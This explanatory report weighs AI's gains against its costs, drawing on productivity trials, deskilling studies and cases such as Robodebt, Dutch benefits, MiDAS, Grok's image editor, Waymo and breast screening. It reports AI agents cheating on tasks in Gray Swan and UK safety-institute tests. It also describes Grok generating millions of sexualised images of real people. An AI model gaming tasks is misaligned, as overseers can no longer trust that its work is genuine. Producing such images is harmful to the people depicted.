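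Small differences between AI agents can help them coordinate. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that could complete eight jobs only if at least six of them chose one service and at least two chose the other. Groups lost fewer jobs when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. In two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases, so the improvement came from the agents no longer all making the same choice at once.

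### Error rates fall while use grows

The clearest evidence that newer models fail less often comes from tests of cheating. In Gray Swan's tests, the cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. That comparison is less fair because Flash models are smaller and cheaper. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a smaller drop in the AISI tests, from 14.1% for GPT-5.4 to 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The safety gap between teams and single agents does not clearly shrink in more capable models.

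The use of AI agents may be growing faster than their failure rates are falling. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications would include AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% a year earlier. The essay also argues that losses have stayed in the thousands of dollars only because people still give agents small jobs.

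A hypothetical company shows how these changes could interact. Each task its agents do is worth £10, and each case of cheating costs £50. The cheating rates come from Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and may be higher than in everyday work, where many tasks offer no shortcut.

| | 1,000 tasks, 14.1% cheating | 8,000 tasks, 4.1% cheating | 8,000 tasks, 4.1% cheating, five times the cost |
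|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | £10,000 | £80,000 | £80,000 |
| Losses from cheating | £7,050 | £16,400 | £82,000 |
| **Net benefit** | **£2,950** | **£63,600** | **−£2,000** |

In the second column, losses more than double, but the company is far better off because its gains grow much faster. In the third column, the agents can reach more important systems, so each case of cheating costs £250. This eliminates the entire gain, even though the newer model cheats less than a third as often. The company would still come out ahead if the more important work also brought in more than £10.25 per task.

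## When do checking and correcting AI output cancel the time it saves?

A person who asks AI to write a single memo or piece of code faces the same trade-off as the company in the last example, but mostly in minutes. AI is worth using when:

Time saved > checking time + (chance of a caught error × correction time) + (chance of an undetected error × its cost)

The time saved is the time the job would have taken by hand, minus the time spent instructing the AI and waiting for it. The harm from an undetected error includes losses to other people, and is converted into working time so that it can be compared with the time saved. The price of the AI tool also counts against the time saved, although it is usually negligible for a single memo.

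### Finding the break-even error rate

Suppose an analyst takes 60 minutes to write a summary by hand. With AI she needs only 10 minutes to explain the job, so she saves 50. She spends 15 minutes checking the draft, which catches 80% of errors. An error she catches takes 30 minutes to correct, and one she misses costs her company five hours. If e is the share of drafts with an error, she breaks even when:

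50 = 15 + (0.8e × 30) + (0.2e × 300)

35 = 84e, so e = 42%

The analyst therefore saves time on average as long as the AI gets fewer than 42% of its drafts wrong. This limit is high, but it falls quickly when the assumptions change.

| Case | Highest error rate at which AI is worth using |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 42% |
| Checking takes 45 minutes | 6% |
| A missed error costs 50 hours | 6% |
| A missed error costs 50 hours, but checking catches 95% | 20% |
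| A missed error costs 50 hours, and 2% of her own summaries would contain one | 15% |

The last row assumes the analyst also makes costly mistakes when she works alone, so only the extra ones are due to AI. If the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong, 2% are still wrong after she checks them, which is no worse than her own work.

Few people know any of these numbers for their own jobs, and experiments show that people can be wrong even about whether AI is saving them time.

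### Experiments with older models

Some of the best evidence of gains comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used data on 5,172 support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell a little. An earlier version of the paper (2023) put the gain for novices and low-skilled agents at 34% and suggested that the assistant was passing on the best agents' methods, in which case those agents had little to learn from it.

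Early studies of programmers also found large gains, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026). In a laboratory experiment, programmers with AI completed a small, well-defined task 55.8% faster. In field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI. Less experienced developers again gained the most.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the programmers had expected it to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

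The programmers accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up took 9% of their time, or about 11 of the 119 minutes they needed with AI for a task that would take 100 minutes without it. That is less than the 19 extra minutes, so checking can't explain the whole slowdown, especially since the programmers also spent less time writing code themselves. They also lost time writing instructions and waiting for answers, and were idle slightly more often.

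Some programmers said that working with AI took less effort, which may help explain why they thought it was faster. If the work was easier, they got a benefit that isn't captured by measuring time. But a manager who relied on their estimates to set deadlines would still have been far off.

This gap between impressions and measurements seems to be common. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found that positive results were more common when researchers asked people for their impressions than when they measured outcomes objectively or tested them statistically. The studies are also hard to compare because together they used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes.

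### What newer models have changed

METR's slowdown result is now dated. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were unreliable on large, complicated projects. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that better models might speed up the same programmers, and that AI might already help with new or unfamiliar projects.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range of 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with a plausible range of 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero savings, but METR believes the true savings were probably larger because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld certain tasks because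 they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't help with the rest. Using AI on all ten would save 20% of the total time. But if the programmer withholds those four tasks, the experiment will show no saving.

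Later evidence points to larger gains, although it comes from counting output instead of timing tasks. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft between January and April 2026. It estimates that engineers who adopted coding agents completed about 24% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, than they would have without the agents. The engineers already had an older AI assistant, so this gain is in addition to any from that tool. But pull request counts are an imperfect measure of productivity, because one large request can be split into three small ones and a completed change may be worth very little.

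The price of the tools can also matter when use is heavy. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a press report that the heaviest AI user at Meta used 281 billion tokens in 30 days. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies charge for AI, and at the price of one Anthropic model, that many would cost more than $1.4 million.

The most striking numbers come from AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), writing for METR, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the total output of the company's researchers. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group, used AI models to estimate how long work on OpenAI's public Codex project would take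 an experienced programmer without AI. It found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor's work was estimated at over 24 hours.

Newer tools still don't help everyone. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an AI agent did not help robotics developers in industry finish more tasks, finish them faster or write programs that worked better. It did worst on the tasks where the researchers had expected it to do best, which were the ones most like those in their earlier tests. The developers' inexperience with agents was a major factor. The gap in code quality narrowed between the two days of the study, so practice may help, but most of the gap in how well the programs worked remained.

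### When colleagues do the checking

The break-even condition includes losses to everyone, but the person using AI may consider only their own time. Someone who sends an AI-written report without reading it saves checking time, but a colleague then has to work out what the report means and redo the parts that are wrong.

BetterUp, a leadership coaching company, and researchers at Stanford University surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025 about "workslop", their term for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance (Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025). BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and that each case took an average of two hours to resolve. Respondents estimated that workslop made up 15.4% of the work content they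 received, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. The largest share of workslop, 40%, came from colleagues of similar rank, and 18% went from staff to their managers.

BetterUp puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop:

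$186 × 4,000 employees × 12 months = about $9 million

Averaged over the whole workforce, the cost is about $74 per person per month. Even this figure depends on people correctly recalling how much time they lost and guessing that AI wrote the material. The survey also doesn't estimate how much time people would have lost to confusing memos without AI, or subtract the time senders saved. BetterUp advertises its own coaching platform as a solution, so it benefits if companies think the problem is large.

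The survey can still illustrate why someone might skip checks that would save the company time. Suppose the analyst skips her 15-minute check, and any error it would have caught takes up two hours of a colleague's time. Ignoring the time she would have spent on corrections, the company loses time overall if more than one summary in eight contains such an error. But the analyst saves 15 minutes on every summary, so she has little reason to resume checking unless colleagues send the work back.

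Programmers can pass work on in the same way, because someone else usually reviews their code. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. The teams may still have been better off overall. If reviews grew from 5% to 10% of a team's time, for example, a 20% rise in output would more than make up for the lost time. But a serious incident could do far more harm than a slow review, and the growth rates don't show how serious the incidents were.

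### Losing skill through practice with AI

An exercise is worth doing only for what the student learns from it, because nobody needs the answers. Finishing it faster is therefore not a gain in itself.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of AI chatbots in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and the rest without AI. All then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results.

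| Practice method | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

Students seem to have relied too heavily on the ordinary chatbot and learned less as a result. The hints avoided that harm, but students who had them did no better on the test despite solving more than twice as many practice problems. A teacher who looked only at the practice results would have thought either chatbot a great success. The trial covered only four 90-minute sessions, so it can't show whether the loss would last or grow, and newer chatbots might teach better or make it even easier to avoid thinking.

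### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopies?

Experienced professionals could also lose skills. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. In examinations done without AI, the only ones studied, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the doctors began using AI to 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The drop was six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

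The study was observational, so the researchers did not control what else changed between the two periods they compared. After the centres introduced AI, the date of an examination determined whether it was switched on, but patients were not assigned in any similar way to the periods before and after its introduction. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking for growths.

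Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, so the two groups could still have differed in ways that affected the results. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed. These adenomas are more likely than others to become cancer, but they were rare, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

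The choice of baseline also affects how useful the AI appears. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before they had AI. If using AI caused the drop in their unassisted detection rate, trials that compare AI with the unassisted work of doctors who regularly use it will overstate its benefits.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the colonoscopies that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

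| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group clearly gained or lost skill afterwards. However, some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and two years of ordinary practice could have hidden a small loss.

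The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore fade once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up AI permanently, but less so for one whose system fails for a day, because that is closer to the Polish situation.

Even if doctors lose some skill, patients can still benefit as long as the AI is working. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, AI raised adenoma detection rates among doctors of every skill level (reported in Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*).

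### What separates gain from loss

AI tends to help most when its output is easy to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) compares two medical trials that illustrate this. In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of 105,934 women, doctors using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their scan-reading workload fell by 44%. In the other trial, 50 doctors diagnosed complicated written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

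Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Doctors in the second trial would also have scored higher if they had simply accepted the AI's answers, so its benefits can be lost through how people use it as well as through its mistakes.

Beginners often gain most from AI, as the customer-support agents did, but they are also less able to recognise bad advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real medical systems, so these drops are probably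 larger than they would be in ordinary practice. Training may not fully solve the problem either. In another trial, wrong advice from a chatbot misled doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be. In the starting case, the analyst's 15-minute check saves more time than it takes only if more than about 7% of the AI's drafts contain an error. If a missed error wastes 50 hours instead of five, the threshold falls to 0.6%. As models improve, people can therefore reasonably stop checking many everyday tasks, but they should keep checking the ones where a mistake would be very serious.

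Checking AI output carefully may be hard when almost every check finds nothing. In a small British study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers examined scans with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had failed to mark was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

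## In which documented cases did harm exceed benefit?

Skipping human checks can do much more damage when a computer decides who owes the government money. Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Michigan's MiDAS system each led officials to wrongly accuse thousands of people. In early 2026, the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people on an unprecedented scale. Of these cases, Robodebt has the most complete financial accounts, which show a net loss of more than A$1 billion.

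None of the three government systems was advanced AI. Robodebt and MiDAS mostly applied simple rules, and the Dutch tax authority used an older kind of statistical model to choose which families to investigate.

### How Robodebt created false debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, an Australian government computer system compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with the pay their employers had reported to the tax office for a longer period, often a year. Recipients had to explain any difference. If they didn't, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights and charged them for any benefits they had received beyond what that average income allowed.

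Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 each time she claimed, and the system bills her for money she was entitled to.

Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. (Australia's prime minister gave a higher figure of 526,000 people in 2023.)

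Before Robodebt, staff examined about 20,000 files for each year of data and could ask employers for details, according to the public inquiry's findings in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Robodebt began with 866,857 mismatches from three years of data, about 14 times as many per year. It also reversed the burden of proof, so people had to find evidence of what they had earned as much as five years earlier. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* cites University of Queensland researchers who found that the system could not handle casual work, or even two spellings of an employer's name.

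### Why it ran for more than four years

Officials had early warnings. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the cabinet proposal left averaging out and wrongly stated that the method of calculating debts would not change. Pilot results implied that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Managers measured success by the number of reviews and the money saved, so a false debt counted towards their targets until it was overturned.

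Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the government kept issuing them. By early 2017, staff, welfare groups and journalists had publicly described the problems. The minister in charge responded with a media campaign that singled out some recipients who had complained.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, had one of the best chances to end the scheme that year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. Another had misled a second department in 2015, while the cabinet proposal was being prepared. The commission found that both officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared four other people.

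### Robodebt's full account

The royal commission, the public inquiry into Robodebt, estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back. The prime minister read out those totals in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It later extended the scheme to more years of data, and AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* gives a savings target of A$4.7 billion.

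That left a net cost of A$565 million in 2023. The settlement that the court approved in June 2026 roughly doubles it.

| Item | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Estimated savings | +406.2 |
| Running, suspending and winding back the scheme | −971.4 |
| Compensation under the 2026 settlement | −475.0 |
| Victims' legal costs under the 2026 settlement | −13.5 |
| Cost of assessing and paying claims | −60.0 |
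| **Net result** | **−1,113.7** |

The three settlement figures are upper limits, and the government gets back any compensation left over. Savings would have had to be 3.7 times as high to cover the costs.

The table leaves out the A$751 million in wrongly collected debts because the government returned it. It also leaves out an earlier settlement of A$112 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme included settlement costs in its chapter on the economic damage, so the A$971 million probably already contains that payment.

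Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025) gives a larger figure of A$2.4 billion for repayments and compensation. The unlawful debts and the compensation from both settlements add up to almost exactly this amount, so it seems to include about A$1 billion in debts that the government cancelled before anyone paid them. The government gave up no money it was owed by cancelling these false debts, although the people who were billed may have worried about them for years.

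The table is closer to the government's accounts than to a full measure of social harm. Compensation moves money from taxpayers to victims, so it counts toward social harm only as a rough estimate of what the victims suffered, and that estimate is probably too low. About 116,000 people registered for the 2026 settlement, so more than 300,000 of those with unlawful debts will get nothing from it. The royal commission did not try to put a value on the wider costs to society.

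The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after receiving debts, and it knew of a third death that appeared to be connected to the scheme. The settlement allows claims by people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death, but caps compensation for the illness at A$50,000. Valuing the three deaths at an illustrative A$5 million each would add only A$15 million to the loss, or a little over 1%, which few people would accept as their share of the harm.

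Victims are also still waiting for settlement payments. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750 should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

### What would have happened without Robodebt?

The net loss is A$1.11 billion only if the government would have recovered none of the A$406 million without Robodebt. But staff were already reviewing the most suspicious files, and the royal commission thought those reviews had probably found most of the overpayments. The government could also have hired more reviewers.

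| What the government would have done instead | Robodebt's net result |
|---|---|
| Recovered none of the A$406 million | −A$1.11 billion |
| Recovered half of it by lawful reviews | −A$1.32 billion |
| Recovered all of it by lawful reviews | −A$1.52 billion |

These figures exclude the extra reviewers' wages, which would narrow the differences. But Robodebt lost more than A$1 billion on any of these comparisons.

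The government's budget is a poor measure of whether the scheme did more harm than good. Departmental lawyers had said that the scheme might need a change in the law. If Parliament had made averaging legal, the government might have kept the A$751 million and paid no compensation. It would then have recorded a large gain, even though people would have paid the same false debts and suffered the same distress.

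In early 2017, ministers could no longer recover the money spent on building the system, but stopping it then would have avoided almost three more years of false debts, many of the later refunds and much of the compensation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and must later show that they were entitled to it. After a case of organised benefit fraud became public in 2013, politicians pressed the tax authority to be much stricter, and the authority had to show that its fraud work recovered enough money to pay for itself. A statistical model trained on past claims gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with high scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

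Officials, not the model, decided how much parents had to repay. For years they demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could mean tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often without good evidence, and then refused them a payment plan.

The repair has cost far more than expected. By the end of 2025 the government had spent about €6.9 billion on it and had recognised 43,753 victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the Dutch lower house. That is about €158,000 per victim, although the average victim received about €40,400 after a full assessment. The rest goes on other expenses, including debt repayment, local support services and claims staff. The government has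 set aside €11.6 billion in total and hopes to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027.

Such a scheme has been difficult to run accurately. Officials initially rejected about a third of the people they later recognised as victims (14,805). They also missed 14,083 of 17,937 court-ordered deadlines for deciding cases. Almost 1,600 full-time staff were still working on the repair in March 2026.

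The €6.9 billion is the cost of repair so far, not a direct measure of harm. About 60% of victims received the standard minimum of €30,000 after their full assessment, which may be more than some of them lost but is far too little for others. The government accepted in a letter published by the Dutch parliament that no sum could fully make up for what happened to some parents and their children. Even so, the fraud checks would have had to save €6.9 billion just to cover the cost of repair.

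It is harder to establish how much of this harm the model caused. Without it, officials would have chosen families to investigate in some other way and would still have demanded the full benefit back. The model probably affected which families were harmed, and it made foreign nationals more likely to be suspected, but the all-or-nothing repayments caused most of the financial damage. Attributing the whole €6.9 billion to the model would greatly overstate the harm it added.

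The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed often lost. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned her superiors in 2017 that the authority had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. They did not act on her advice, and the public learned of her memo only in 2020. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Palmen later became the minister in charge of redress for the parents and signed the February 2026 progress report (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026).

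### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. It cost about $47 million and was supposed to replace ageing computers, reduce staff costs and catch more fraud. For almost two years, it could issue fraud findings without an official reviewing the case.

Like Robodebt, the system sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over weeks they had not worked. It then sent the worker a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking once they found a job. If no answer came within ten days, the system could treat the lack of a reply as evidence of fraud. The state demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a bill for $5,000. The state collected the money by seizing tax refunds and part of people's wages.

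The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automated fraud findings and announced in December 2016 that about 93% were wrong. Some of the people wrongly accused may still have been overpaid by mistake, since an overpayment isn't fraud unless the person meant to deceive. The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit, or an average of less than $1,000 for each of the nearly 21,000 wrong findings.

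Accused people found it hard to stop the system because many learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, often after the deadline to appeal had passed. The agency also had a financial reason to continue, because penalties went into a fund it could use. It restored human review in 2015, after claimants and a trade union sued.

These figures show a net loss from the automated fraud findings, but not necessarily from MiDAS as a whole. The software also processed ordinary claims, and the agency kept using it for that after the fraud findings stopped.

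### Grok's image editor

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was the only advanced AI of the four. In late December 2025, it gained a feature that let users of the social network X edit pictures other users had posted. Many used it to make women, and sometimes children, appear in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly, where the people shown could see them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times, using a narrower definition and a nine-day period, estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Both figures are estimates of images rather than victims, since one person can appear in hundreds of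 images. The campaign group did not check whether people had consented or whether the original picture was already sexual.

xAI reacted much faster than the three governments, but its early response was weak. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but also meant that people who wanted to make them had to pay the company. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January X announced that it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters found in early February that Grok would still sometimes do so, even when they told it that the person had not agreed.

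There is no repair bill for Grok's image editor to compare with Robodebt's, so the judgment that harm exceeded benefit rests on a comparison with a safer version of the editor. xAI could have released the same editor with a block on undressing real people, which would have prevented most of the harm with little effect on legitimate users. Grok as a whole may still bring a net benefit, because people also use it to answer questions and write code.

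### Which lessons apply to advanced AI?

In all three government cases, automated systems could generate accusations much faster than people could correct them. Advanced AI makes that imbalance easier to create because it can also write the letters and answer the phone. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a month with a 2% error rate, and each appeal takes an official five hours. If everyone with a wrong decision appeals, the agency needs 10,000 hours of staff time a month, or around 70 full-time officials, which it won't have if it has dismissed its reviewers to save money.

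Whatever technology a system uses, it also matters who has to act when its result is uncertain. Robodebt and MiDAS both treated a failure to reply as proof of a debt, although people often don't reply because they have moved house, fallen ill or not understood the letter. A language model that drafts clearer letters would help some of them, but a failure to reply would still count as proof.

The lesson about finding errors is harder to apply to advanced AI. Anyone with a calculator and a set of payslips could show that averaging was wrong, and the same mistake appeared in every affected case. A language model's mistakes can vary from case to case, and even its developers may be unable to explain a particular one. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine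 them, which would have exposed averaging at once. But a welfare recipient would learn almost nothing from the billions of numbers inside a language model, so the commission's other proposals, for a clear route to a review and a body that audits results, matter more for advanced AI.

A modern model could also avoid some of the old errors by matching two spellings of the same employer, reading scanned payslips and detecting when someone had worked for only half the year. If it had been used to pick out files for a human reviewer, it might have recovered real overpayments with far fewer false accusations. But it could not have made Robodebt lawful, and managers who ignored their own lawyers because they wanted savings might also have ignored a model's warnings.

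### Waymo's crash record

Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a peer-reviewed paper (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), its researchers compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with an estimate of how often human drivers crash on similar roads in the same cities. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes causing a suspected serious injury or death, with a plausible range of 39% to 99%. The company's data up to June 2025, covering 96 million miles, showed 91% fewer such crashes and 80% fewer that caused any injury.

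The company that benefits from the result made the comparison, which wasn't a randomised trial. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, so the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. Serious crashes are harder to leave unreported, so the figure for them is more reliable, even though the numbers are small. American companies must report crashes involving driverless cars to the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check much of the data.

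Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have been involved in only about one over the distance Waymo had covered by June 2025.

The right comparison also depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. Unlike a private car, a taxi drives some miles empty. If a five-mile trip requires eight miles of driving by a Waymo, and each of those miles is 91% less likely to involve a serious crash, the trip is still about 86% less likely to involve one than if the passenger had driven. For someone who would have taken a train, which is very safe, the benefit could disappear.

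Waymo has also had failures that an average crash rate doesn't capture. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights and left many of its taxis, which all run the same software, stuck in the road at once.

### AI in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial, a large Swedish study, provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support. AI cut radiologists' scan-reading workload by 44%. The software gave each scan a risk score. In the AI group, one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest scores, while two radiologists read every scan in the comparison group.

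Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have made the woman ill, so finding more cancers doesn't prove a benefit. The researchers therefore waited two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. They published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
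| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not clearly worse, but it can't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

The extra cancers in the table cannot all be counted as lives saved. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, when some might have been harder to treat, and a few might never have caused harm. The trial has not yet shown whether fewer women die.

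The trial took place in one region of Sweden with experienced radiologists and a single AI product, so its results may not hold everywhere. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each scan, so hospitals there could save much less reading time.

### What separated the good cases from the bad ones

| Case | Did anyone detect errors? | Could people appeal? | How fast did it grow? | Who gained from continuing? |
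|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes, early, but managers and ministers ignored them | Yes, but they had to find old payslips, and winning changed only their own case | From about 20,000 reviews per year of data to hundreds of thousands | Ministers and officials with savings targets |
| Dutch benefits | Yes, by parents and at least one official lawyer | Yes, but the highest court backed the authority until 2019 | Over several years | A tax authority under pressure to recover money |
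| MiDAS | Mostly after people had lost money | Often too late, because they had not seen the notice | About 21,000 wrong findings in under two years | The agency, which could use the penalties |
| Grok | Within days, because the images were public | Only by reporting an image after Grok had posted it | Millions of images in 11 days | X and xAI, through attention and subscriptions |
| Waymo | Yes, through compulsory crash reports | Injured people can claim or sue | City by city, over years | Waymo, its passengers and probably other road users |
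| MASAI | Yes, by counting missed cancers for two years | A radiologist made every final decision | At a few sites, within a trial | The health service and probably patients |

Detecting errors was not enough. People noticed the mistakes in Robodebt and Grok early, but they had no power to stop the systems, and those who had that power benefited from letting them run. Waymo also makes money by continuing to operate, but a regulator can take its cars off the road. California did this to Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, when it suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

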